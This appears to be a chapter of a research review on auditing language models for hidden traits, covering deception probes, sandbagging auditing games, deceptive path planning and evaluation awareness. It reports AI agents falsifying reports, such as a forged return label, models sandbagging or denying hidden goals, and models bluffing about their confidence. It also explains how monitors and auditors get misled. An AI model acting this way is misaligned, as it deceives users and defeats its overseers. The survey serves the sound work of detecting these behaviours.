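Two methods from later in 2026 change the model, or a copy of it, so that it talks about its trait more readily, which leaves the investigator less to work out.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each model describe its own behaviours. The adapter also works on models that were not used to train it. The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of audits with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. That comparison probably predates the correction of the faulty AuditBench models. The best of the other tools now scores 58.0%, so the adapter may have little or no lead.

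On the Llama version of the model with the hidden objective, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, while the unaltered model disclosed 2. The adapter never revealed that the model was seeking high scores, so it would have failed the task set for the human teams.

The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that were hiding their abilities, 33.0% of the responses described behavior of this kind. So did 15.8% of the responses from AuditBench models, which were not hiding their abilities. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.6 for a single response.

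In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a fresh copy of Llama, the "student", to imitate a suspect model's answers to everyday questions. The student seemed to pick up knowledge of the hidden behaviour faster than the habit of concealing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read three answers to questions that pressed the model about itself. Claude did not know what the behaviour was and could conclude that there was none. It correctly named at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of attempts with students and 38% with the original models.

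The researchers also trained a student on answers from a model with no planted trait. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, that student falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of its answers. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with the user, the figure was 16.5%, mostly because the questions pushed it to invent a goal. This control is useful, but it measures false confessions, not how often Sonnet 4.5 would have wrongly flagged a harmless model.

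The 78% comes from the easiest quarter of AuditBench, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. Students of models given the stronger training gained much less. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that those models had lost much of their awareness of the behaviour, which would leave less for a student to reveal.

### Audits with nothing to find

In some tests, the investigator is told what kind of behaviour to look for. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reuses the AuditBench investigator and tells it to look for a bias in favour of something, without saying what. An audit succeeds only if the final report names the exact preference, such as one for owls or for Fanta. This is stricter than accepting one correct guess in ten, but the investigator still starts with information that an auditor of a real model would not have.

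Only the saboteur audit shows how an auditor judged whole models that might have been harmless. It included two harmless models, and the auditor cleared both. An auditor who wrongly accused 78% of harmless models would still clear both about 5% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence of how often such an audit would accuse a harmless model.

These audits also cover few traits. The game with the human teams had one model and one objective. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and its main results all come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

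AuditBench could at least measure false alarms without much new work. Its developers could train more versions of PRISM-4 in the same ways but with no unwanted behaviour, mix them with the others, and let the investigator report that it found nothing. They would also have to stop telling it that there is always something to find.

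## Classifiers that read a model's internal activity

Investigator agents often had the evidence they needed but misread it. A probe avoids the need to interpret evidence by turning a model's activations into a single score, such as how likely the model is to be lying. It also takes far less compute than having a second model read every message.

### How a linear probe works

At each of its layers, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each list. A basic linear probe uses the activations from one layer, often near the middle.

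Researchers first collect the model's activations from labelled cases. In a common method, which Cooney and colleagues took from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), the model processes simple factual statements after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and that instruction serves as the label.

They then fit the probe. For a token with activations h, the score is

s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

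The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along it the token lies. Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise the average penalty over N examples,

L = (1/N) Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)),

where yᵢ is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. A deceptive example with a score of 3 has a penalty of 0.05, and one with a score of −3 has a penalty of 3.05.

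To score a new reply, researchers run it through the model and either average the token scores or take the highest one. Some first add a question such as "Did you lie?" and use only the activations at the yes-or-no answer.

Finally, researchers set a threshold by scoring a set of harmless conversations and choosing a value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed. This step is easy to get wrong. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the published code for it, the 2025 probe's hit rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

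A threshold set on one kind of text may also not suit another. On models trained to lie, the same type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

### Labels from a game

Games help with labelling because the software records every role and private fact. In Among Us, it logs where each player went, what they saw and who killed whom. If an impostor kills someone in Electrical and then claims to have been elsewhere, the log proves the claim false.

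Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game *Among Us* with five crewmates and two impostors. The models received the rules but no examples of how to deceive. GPT-4o-mini, which was given each player's role, graded every step separately for lying and deception. Lying meant saying something false, while deception could also involve true statements, for instance to change the subject.

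The researchers then trained probes on layer 20 of Phi-4. They trained one probe only on contrasting examples of honesty and dishonesty, without any game data. On the game transcripts, it detected lying with an AUROC of 0.94 and deception with an AUROC of 0.99.

The higher figure may be the less impressive one, because Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe the deception label as "very correlated" with the impostor role. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the role, since an impostor's instructions state it and the activations at each token can reflect any of the text before it. Actions can also reveal the role, as 77% of them were not speech and only impostors can kill or travel through vents. The researchers acknowledge that their probes might detect words associated with a role, and they saw high scores on harmless words such as "suspicion". However, they report AUROCs above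 0.95 even on deceptive statements without the player's written reasoning.

A detector that only identifies a speaker's role can look like a good lie detector. Suppose impostors and crewmates make equally many statements, and 60% of the impostors' statements and 2% of the crewmates' are false. A detector that flags all of the impostors' statements and none of the crewmates' would have an AUROC of 0.84 for lies.

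### Separating lies from deceptive roles

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a set of Among Us statements in which a speaker's role does not predict whether a statement is false. The set has 1,616 statements of each kind.

| Speaker | False statements | Statements with no falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | All from normal play | 313 from normal play, 1,303 written under an instruction to be truthful or confess |
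| Crewmate | All written under an instruction to lie | All from normal play |

Impostors make half of the false statements and half of the true ones. A detector that flags every impostor would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 on this set. To do better, a probe has to use something that differs between true and false statements by players with the same role.

Classifiers could still use one shortcut. Crewmates rarely lie, so Hollinsworth and colleagues had to tell models to do so, and then deleted that instruction from the transcript. A classifier that could recognise both a player's role and text written on instruction would get 95% of the labels right by assuming that crewmates lie only when told to and impostors lie unless told not to. A linear probe would struggle to combine the two clues, but a more complex one might manage it. Avalon could supply more natural examples because, as Clay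 and colleagues point out, players on both sides may lie in that game.

The study also included a bargaining game in which neither role requires lying, but role and falsehood were still related. Sellers, who alone know an item's true condition, told 2,661 of the 3,477 falsehoods, while buyers made 1,967 of the 3,477 honest statements. Labeling every seller's statement false and every buyer's statement honest would be right 67% of the time.

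These games are part of FIBS, a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half contain a *knowing falsehood*, a statement the model believes is false. Most transcripts are existing conversations with a follow-up question added, so the model may lie about an earlier honest answer or confess to an earlier lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

The researchers' Among Us set excludes statements that are misleading but not false. In the Among Us games that Milkowski and Weninger studied, impostors mostly misled others by being vague and seldom lied outright, so even a perfect detector of falsehoods would have missed most of their deception.

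### What the FIBS probes detected

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones to a small neural network that combines six layers and many tokens. They tested the probes on agents doing ordinary computer tasks. Some of the agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't have, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

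The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one collection of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best models that read the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen agent, one probe's detection rate for steps after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3, a large open model used as a monitor. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set.

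Some of this advantage may come from the classifiers' access to the agent's activations, which can reflect the instruction to pursue a side task. The monitors could not read the agent's instructions or reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the harmless steps included some that agents took after receiving the instruction but before starting the side task. The researchers set the 1% threshold using the harmless steps from the test itself, so the false-positive rate could be higher on new tasks. Commercial monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the best open ones because their providers blocked many of the requests.

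A harder test used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. When two models deny the same goal and only one has it, a reader can't tell from the text of the denial which is lying. A FIBS probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

Probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models with hidden goals. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on their models. Larger probes and more varied training data may explain the improvement, but a simpler method worked as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the most complex probe.

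The probes also detected falsehoods that the researchers had not planted. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and all four kinds of probe separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The test excluded answers that were only partly false.

### Reading one model through another

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for deception that nobody had instructed. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and other apps, under pressures such as a failing tool or an order that conflicted with the user's request. In one case, an agent could not forward a return label because the file was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original name, sent that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

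A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of what that agent had seen and done. Among the cases it could decide, the judge found deception in 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none for Claude Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to detect three kinds of deception: false claims (falsification), omissions and evasive wording.

| What the probes had to detect | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
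|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification (37 cases) | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three kinds (39 cases) | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe had a high AUROC (0.979) but caught only 21 of the 37 cases (56.8%) at the 2% threshold and 7 at the 1% threshold. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 56.8% rate runs from 41% to 71%.

The false-positive rates are also per harmless turn, not per task. Tasks averaged 16 turns, and one false alarm is enough to flag a whole task, so the share of harmless tasks flagged could be higher than 2%, up to about 5%. This limit follows from the probe's AUROC of 0.979, because a probe that misses 43% of positive cases while flagging a share F of harmless tasks can have an AUROC of at most 1 − 0.43F.

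The tested transcripts came from Gemini models, whose activations are not available to outsiders. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained the probes on its activations. GLM had not chosen any of the actions or written any of the reports. The probes measured how it represented another agent's false report, so their scores are not evidence that GLM itself is disposed to deceive.

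GLM's activations are only indirect evidence about Gemini, because they cannot reveal anything Gemini knew that did not show in the transcript. Two agents that produced the same transcript, one by mistake and the other on purpose, would get the same score. The method is therefore a cheap way to monitor text from agents whose activations nobody outside the company can read. Hollinsworth and colleagues could tell apart two identical denials because they had access to the activations of the model making the statement, which this method lacks.

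### A topic, a passing state or a disposition

A high score shows that a probe has found some difference between the two groups of examples, but that difference may not be honesty. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on smaller samples of the same data, the probes pointed in different directions but performed equally well. Several directions can fit the same labels, just as many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

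Some probes respond to the topic or style of a text. *Position* (2026) found that probes often flagged harmless text that resembles deception, such as sarcasm, games of giving only wrong answers, and requests to translate a deceptive line. In Among Us, an internal feature associated with contexts involving deception had an AUROC of 0.18 for detecting impostors, meaning it was usually more active in crewmates. This may be because honest players spend more time analysing deception.

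Other probes respond to whether the model is following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues asked models simple questions and told them to put the answer in a particular kind of bracket. They then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. All but one of the earlier probes they tested gave the wrong answer a higher truthfulness score most of the time, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception tended to give reversed results elsewhere. This weakness matters in hidden-role games because an impostor that lies is following its instructions.

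The same researchers also gave true and false answers the same role-play instruction, so that a probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart. One probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the "Did you lie?" probe's fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A new probe scored 0.98 after training that included cases where following the instruction meant answering falsely. Better training examples can therefore remove a known shortcut, but others may remain. On Gemma 4, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all of the researchers' three tests for specific shortcuts but scored only 0.17 on the role-play answers.

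Even a probe that does detect lying only picks up what the model is doing at that moment. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. When users asked about the hidden goal, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the denials to free users, no higher than its 2% false-positive rate.

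The model had the same weights in both cases, and the same disposition to favour Bird Labs when talking to enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal while talking to a free user. If so, its denial is not a lie, and the probe is right not to flag it. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would conclude that it had no hidden disposition.

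A similar pattern appeared in a model trained to do badly on maths questions in English. The probe barely detected the model's false denials at first, with an AUROC of 0.63, but the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. Auditors using a probe to find a lasting disposition therefore still have to find the situations that bring it out.

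## How far an agent can mislead its observers

An agent is harder to audit if it knows how auditors interpret its behaviour and chooses what to show them. Researchers have studied this most precisely in *deceptive path planning*, where an agent moves towards a hidden goal while someone watches. The agent predicts what an observer using inverse planning would infer from each route, then picks one that leads to the wrong inference.

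### Hiding a goal on a grid

An agent can keep several goals equally plausible (*ambiguity*) or make a false goal look likelier than the true one (*exaggeration*). Either may lengthen its route. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, write the trade-off as

L = (1 − ω)·r + ω·d.

The agent tries to maximize L, where r is the ordinary reward for a step, d measures how much the path misleads the observer, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much d counts relative to r.

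The earlier grid has a star in the top left corner and a triangle in the top right. In this example, the agent wants the star. The observer again uses inverse planning with β = 1, starting from 50%.

| Route | Steps | Observer's probability for the star, after each step before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: left, left, up, up | 4 | 88%, 98%, 99% |
| Ambiguous: up, up, left, left | 4 | 50%, 50%, 88% |
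| Exaggerated: up, right, up, left, left, left | 6 | 50%, 12%, 12%, 50%, 88% |

The ambiguous agent takes no extra steps here, because it has to move up twice anyway and does so first. An observer who names the likelier goal after two steps would be right about the direct agent, have to guess about the ambiguous one, and be wrong about the exaggerating one.

Let r be −1 for every step, and let d be the probability of the triangle minus that of the star. The exaggerated route takes two extra steps, but its total L is higher than the ambiguous route's when ω is above about 0.57. But above that value, the agent would do better still by lingering beside the triangle and never going to the star, because the gain from each misleading step there exceeds the step's penalty.

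Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, avoid this problem by requiring the agent to reach its goal and by giving each step a cost that is never negative. For exaggeration, the cost is

f = 1 + P(true goal) − P(likeliest false goal),

and for ambiguity it is the sum of |P(G) − P(G′)| over all pairs of goals. The agent minimises the total. Deadlines limit it further. In a simulation on Manhattan's road network, the agent had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 80%. Given 40 minutes, it first drove towards the false destination, but given 30 it took the shortest route.

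The agent can mislead the observer only because the observer expects it to act efficiently. If β is 0.25 instead of 1, the step to the right lowers the star's probability to 38% rather than 12%. If β is 0, the probability stays at 50% whatever the agent does. Savas and colleagues also found that misleading is impossible when the observer expects random behaviour, and their agent then takes the shortest route. But such an observer can't learn anything from an honest agent either.

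### People and algorithms as observers

An agent can mislead people about its goal by taking an exaggerated route. Savas and colleagues showed 320 people online part of a route on a nine-by-nine grid and asked which of two goals the agent was heading for. The exaggerated route led to wrong answers ten times as often as the shortest route, and twice as often as a route from an earlier method that makes only local improvements. Visiting the false goal first also worked well. But in a test with four possible goals and 240 new participants, that strategy happened to produce the shortest route, and it misled significantly fewer people than the planned exaggeration.

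Liu and colleagues warned their 69 participants that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of the route, people did little better than guessing. They were less accurate overall than a simple algorithm that made no allowance for deception, even when the agent was honest. Early in the honest agent's routes, they tended to favour a wrong destination, presumably because they expected a trick. The study had no unwarned group, so it's unclear how much of this the warning caused. Misleading observers also made some agents' routes longer. One agent that mixed in deliberately irrational moves sometimes took more than four times as many steps as necessary.

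Too much suspicion can hurt the observer. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer who chooses between two fruits while a seller watches and uses the choice to set later prices. A buyer who foresees this makes a choice that reveals less about its tastes. A seller who foresees the buyer's trick reinterprets the choice or ignores it. In similar simulations, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* found that overcautious agents mistook a sincere partner for a trickster and lost out as a result.

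A fixed trick also becomes less effective if the observer learns the agent's real goal after each attempt. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 journeys in a row. Each time, a neural network saw roughly the first half of the path, guessed the goal, and was then given the right answer. It soon recognised the fixed deceptive routes. When an agent changed its routes and anticipated how the network would learn, its goal stayed hard to guess for much longer, and its paths were only slightly longer. But when simulated pirates used the network's guesses to chase the agents, they caught every type of agent more often as the network gained experience.

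This result is only partly relevant to audits. The agent received the network's guesses after every journey, which a model under audit normally would not. The observer could only watch, and *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) notes that earlier work on deceptive planning generally assumes such a passive observer. An auditor who can set up new situations is harder to fool with a single well-planned route.

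### Reputation and overstated confidence

An agent that misleads an observer it will deal with again may lose future business. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses when this threat is enough to keep an agent honest.

A user has two tasks, one after the other. For each, the user can pay an AI agent a fee to do it or do it themselves, which takes more effort but always succeeds. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other to the user. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user does not know the agent's chance of success, or whether the agent is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and reports whatever pays best. The user can learn from the agent's successes and failures, but only on tasks they delegate.

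Suppose the agent's chance of success, p, is low, and the user delegates only after a high report. By bluffing, the agent gains the fee c now. If a failure would destroy the user's trust, the agent risks losing the next fee. Let δ be the weight it puts on the first task and 1 − δ the weight on the second. Bluffing every time then pays if

δc > (1 − δ)(1 − p)c.

With p = 15%, the value in the experiment below, δ has to be above 0.46.

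Arghal and colleagues call a reputation *fragile* if it would not survive a failure and *robust* if it would. An agent with a robust reputation can bluff every time without losing it. An *exposed* reputation would not survive constant bluffing even if the agent succeeded, so constant bluffing is worthwhile only if the agent values the current fee more than the next one. Users who trust an agent more are more likely to blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent with a better reputation can bluff more freely.

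Even a patient agent with a fragile reputation bluffs some of the time. If strategic agents never bluffed, users would treat every failure after a high report as bad luck, and a bluff would not hurt the agent's reputation. A strategic agent could then gain by bluffing, so honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this game.

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, play a strategic agent of high ability. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so overstated confidence could not be an honest mistake. Overall, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where its chance was low. The next table compares its bluffing rate with the equilibrium rate, in per cent.

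| Reputation | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust: model | 55 | 64 | 58 | 75 |
| Robust: equilibrium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fragile: model | 57 | 59 | 53 | 69 |
| Fragile: equilibrium | 57 | 57 | 57 | 100 |

For fragile reputations at low δ, the model's rate closely matched the equilibrium rate only on average. The equilibrium rate varied from 14% to 93% with the user's beliefs about the agent, while the model's rate barely changed.

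With a robust reputation, the model bluffed far less than it could have. It became bolder at δ = 0.65 with both kinds of reputation, as if a failure would always lose it the user's trust. Its stated expectations fit this explanation. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's estimate of the probability of delegation averaged 68%. When the next fee was guaranteed, its estimate was less than half of that fee.

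These results come from one model that knew it was playing a strategic agent, so they don't show that it would bluff unprompted. Its overall bluffing rate also ranged from 56% to 86% depending on the wording of the prompt.

In a second experiment, the model answered maths questions and estimated its chance of being right. Its average confidence rose from 82% when it was asked plainly to 86% in the game, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers shrank from 29 percentage points to 14.

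Arghal and colleagues estimate that the bluffing in the first experiment would make a trusting user lose 68% of what they could gain from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could recover only 29% of that loss. Even an ideal observer could not recover the rest, because the reports no longer contain the necessary information.

### The sandbagging game

A model is *sandbagging* if it hides its abilities during a test. Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran a game about this with FAR.AI, a research organisation. The red team trained two models to sandbag and prepared three harmless ones, deliberately making some of the harmless models look suspicious. To establish the ground truth, the red team had to show that each sandbagging model could score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a secret signal. Each harmless model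 had to score no more than five points below the model it came from.

The blue team of three or four people had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give both sandbagging models at least 90% and every harmless model at most 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase and another 80 in the second, when it could also train the models on a few correct answers.

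| Model | Truth | Stated probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its verdict on Oak was correct but rested partly on a mistaken belief, held with 92% confidence, that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test. It was less sure, at 75%, about the hacking challenges, where Oak did sandbag.

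These probabilities give Brier scores of 0.63 and 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But the blue team could win only by stating probabilities of at least 90%, and Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its confidence for that reason.

The red team's training for concealment defeated most of the blue team's methods. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly misled the blue team. Probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

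Training a model on a single correct answer worked best. It restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time before trying this training on Yew or on Oak's hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would probably have helped the team identify Yew as harmless and Oak as sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that such training can remove sandbagging even when testers can't tell where it is occurring. But outside testers often lack the access this training requires, and many open-ended tasks have no perfect answer to train on.

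### How much of the difference is due to concealment

The blue team had done much better in a practice game, where the red team made only a token effort to win. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the three harmless ones. If the moderate suspicion counts as a miss, the blue team judged four of the five models correctly, compared with one of five in the first phase of the real game. With so few models, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in ten. The harmless models in the practice game also had no odd habits to attract suspicion, so concealment by the sandbagging models can explain only part of the gap.

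The contrast with the saboteur audit is even larger, since one auditor correctly classified all five models in two hours. Those saboteurs had not been trained to hide, but the tests also differed in other ways. One blatant act can expose a saboteur, while a sandbagging model's deliberate wrong answer may look just like a weaker model's genuine mistake. All the models in the saboteur audit came from the same original model, whereas the sandbagging game used models of very different abilities. The saboteur audit's harmless models were not designed to look suspicious, and its auditor had experience with similar audits.

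AuditBench keeps more of these factors constant, because it uses the same behaviours and base model with two strengths of training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues' results imply that an investigator using only ordinary chat succeeded in about 37% of audits with the weaker training and 34% with the stronger. This small difference may understate how much concealment can hinder detection, because the training taught the models only to deny their behaviour, whereas the sandbagging models hid the behaviour itself.

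None of these comparisons isolates the effect of concealment, but there is a general reason to treat an observer's accuracy against an unmotivated agent as an upper estimate. An agent that wants to mislead an observer can always act as it would have without that aim. If S(π) is the observer's expected score when the agent follows strategy π, and π₀ is what the agent would do with no reason to hide, then

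min S(π) ≤ S(π₀).

The minimum covers every strategy open to the agent, including π₀, so the best concealment can't raise the observer's score. This holds only if the trait, the observer and the observer's access stay the same.

A real agent may not find the best strategy for misleading its observers. The psychological tactics in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, for example, seem to have made the adviser easier to notice. An agent may also conceal too much or too little if it misjudges its observer, as gpt-oss-120b did in the confidence game. Observers who expect concealment can change their methods, which may recover some of the lost accuracy.

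The blue team's results are not a lower limit for ordinary audits either. Three of its four errors in the first phase were accusations against harmless models, and few developers would deliberately make a harmless model look guilty. The AI Security Institute also suggests that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which could make it easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues agree that this is possible but warn that the model could be harder to catch if it adapted to auditors' attempts to draw out its abilities.

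## Whether results carry over to real settings

Ordinary audits are very different from the sandbagging game, in which one team designed models to fool another. Before applying results from such tests to real models, we need to know whether the tests are valid and whether the results transfer. A test is *valid* if it measures the disposition it is meant to measure. A probe that recognises impostors in Among Us is not a valid test of lie detection, even if it scores highly. A result *transfers* if the observer stays about as accurate with other agents, in other settings and at other base rates.

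Results from a valid test may still carry over poorly. AuditBench checked that its models behave as intended, but the best tool worked far better on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations.

### The same trait, planted in different ways

In July 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery* tested how much detection depends on the way researchers plant a trait. The researchers gave small open models of about a billion parameters each one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up.

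They used seven training methods, some based on example conversations or documents and others on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Most methods added the quirk to a finished model, but the "integrated" method changed part of the data from the model's original DPO stage and reran that stage. This is closer to how a trait might arise in a real model.

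Strong traits are easier to notice than weak ones, so the researchers adjusted the training until different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in relevant conversations. They also trained 96 student models, which picked up a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it.

They then applied four tools that read activations. One was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language. An investigator that did not know the quirk used the oracle's answers to guess it.

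| How the model acquired its quirk | Correct guesses with the oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model given separate DPO training | 6.0% |
| Imitating a model from the integrated method | 4.8% |

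Models that showed their quirks about equally often differed several-fold in how easily the tools could detect those quirks. The researchers suggest that the text used to train quirks into a model has an unnatural style, which leaves signs in the model's activations. A student model never sees that text, so it lacks those signs. If this is right, the tools were partly detecting the training method, which makes the tests less valid as well as less transferable.

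Which training method was hardest to detect also varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated text, which might be expected to hide a quirk, clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so these differences are probably not just noise. However, the researchers tested shuffling only with the cake quirk, which their tools rarely found anyway.

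By contrast, the student models in Prasanna and colleagues' study revealed hidden behaviours more readily than the original models, which had been trained to conceal them. The two results are compatible, because Prasanna and colleagues judged what the students said, whereas The Lottery used tools that read activations, and its students had a different base model from their teachers.

These experiments used tiny models and harmless quirks, so the differences could be larger or smaller for deception in a frontier model. Models matched on how often a quirk appears can also still behave differently, since one might mention submarines in passing and another at length.

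### Damage that gives a model away

Planting a trait can damage a model in ways that help an auditor. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, examined AuditBench models built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 replies, without being told to play PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 of these replies, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the model trained to flatter credited PRISM-4's habit of giving personalised praise.

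These figures imply that an auditor who read 100 replies would expect to find about three that revealed the answer without being prompted by a relevant question.

Arcadia Alignment also found that most of the model organisms it tested had become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, and that its main results came from Llama. Another critic argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well. These are good objections to the claim of general damage, but they don't account for the leaked training material. The second critic also agreed that the planted traits are too conspicuous for testing auditors.

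Leaks like these can inflate the scores of auditing tools. In response to the note, another group described a tool that has a suspect model write many passages, then picks out those to which that model assigns a much higher probability than a trusted model does. The group reported an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, compared with 58.0% for the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. But it warned that future deceptive models would not leak in this way, so success on AuditBench could give a false impression of how well such a tool works.

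### Whether a worst case can stand in for a real one

Model organisms differ in how realistic they are meant to be. Researchers build a *worst-case* model organism to be harder to audit than a real model, so that they can trust a method that works on it. They build a *natural* one by making a plausible change to ordinary training, to learn how a problem might arise and what it would look like. The sandbagging models and the AuditBench models trained not to confess are worst cases. A more natural example is a model that misbehaves in many areas after training on a narrow set of harmful answers.

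The usual defence of worst cases is that their lack of realism errs on the safe side. If S is an observer's score, the defence assumes that

S(worst case) ≤ S(real model).

A high score on the worst case would then guarantee at least as high a score on the real model.

The evidence so far gives little reason to assume that results will carry over to real settings. Training that makes a model harder to audit in one way can make it easier in another. Sheshadri and colleagues' KTO training nearly eliminated confessions, but an error in its data led some models to write the user's next message, which made them easy to recognise. In the Lottery, the hardest models for one tool were often not the hardest for another, so the hardest model for one observer may be easy for another. The students that were hardest for the oracle to read had been trained only to imitate, not to hide anything. A real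 trait that developed gradually during ordinary training might be similarly hard to find.

The defence holds in a narrower form. A tool's success on a worst case supports a conclusion about real models if there is good reason to think that every important difference makes real models easier for that tool to audit. Testing the tool on many models built in different ways, as the Lottery's researchers recommend, makes this more plausible. Failure on a worst case proves that the tool can fail, but not that it would fail on a typical model.

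### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose that it suspects a test in a share q of cases, misbehaves at rate r₁ when it does, and misbehaves at rate r₀ when it does not. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is then

r = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀.

A model might misbehave 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real cases, it will misbehave in 9.5% of those. The test is a valid measure of how the model behaves when it suspects a test, but it greatly understates the risk in real use.

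The example is invented except for the 96% figure, which comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

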